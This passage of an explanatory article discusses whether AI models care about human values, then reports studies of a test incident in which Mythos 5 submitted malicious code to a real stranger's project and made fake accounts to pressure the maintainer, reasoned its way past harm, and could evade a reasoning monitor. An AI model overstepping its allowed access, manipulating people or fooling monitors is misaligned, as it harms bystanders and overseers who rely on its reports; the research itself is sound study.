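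Soares cares most about unusual cases. Soares thinks the hard part is finding concepts that would still be worth pursuing if a very powerful system pursued them as far as it could, rather than knowing to call the emergency services when someone is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett answers that GPT-4 can find such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people can, but most people have never had to find them.

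Some of the disagreement comes from using "human values" in two senses. It can mean what people say they value when asked, which a chatbot can report quite well. It can also mean what people would value after thinking much longer and more clearly than anyone has. Nobody knows the correct answers for the second sense, so it is hard to see what would show that a model had the right concept.

Yudkowsky expects AI to differ most from people in concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction).

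One commenter objected that an AI needs to represent what people want in order to predict their behaviour, however its own mind works. Similarly, a teacher who knows the right answer to a maths problem can more easily predict students' mistakes. This is a good reason to expect language models to have some concept of human values, since they train on vast amounts of text by people pursuing what they want. But the commenter saw little reason to think that the AI would adopt those values.

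### Knowing and acting

Soares accepts that language models show some understanding of human values, but says the worry was always that an AI would know what people value and not care. Fraudsters, for example, need a good understanding of trust to deceive people.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), concerns a model that acted against its own stated judgment. In a July 2026 test, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created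 fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They took a summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

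With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it was no less likely to attack. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs. So a direct order changed its behaviour far more than facts it could correctly interpret when asked.

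Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that allowed it to finish the task. They don't present this as conceptual confusion. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but many real programmers have such a file. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments of this kind than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The bad arguments also all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that was merely confused about what makes someone real should sometimes have given bad arguments for the opposite conclusion.

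In some runs the model may not have thought about harm. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they call their evidence about the causes relatively indirect. The gap also depends partly on which question the models are asked. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, but only three clearly did so where they said the maintainer was real.

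The researchers also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
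| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if doing so were easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated.

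A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic found that, in a separate incident, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Safety researchers who rely on such monitors therefore have to check whether the reasoning is sound, as well as whether it mentions anything harmful.

The newer Claude models' better scores may not reflect better goals. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. They may have become more careful about harming strangers, or they may have developed a clearer concept of a safety test.
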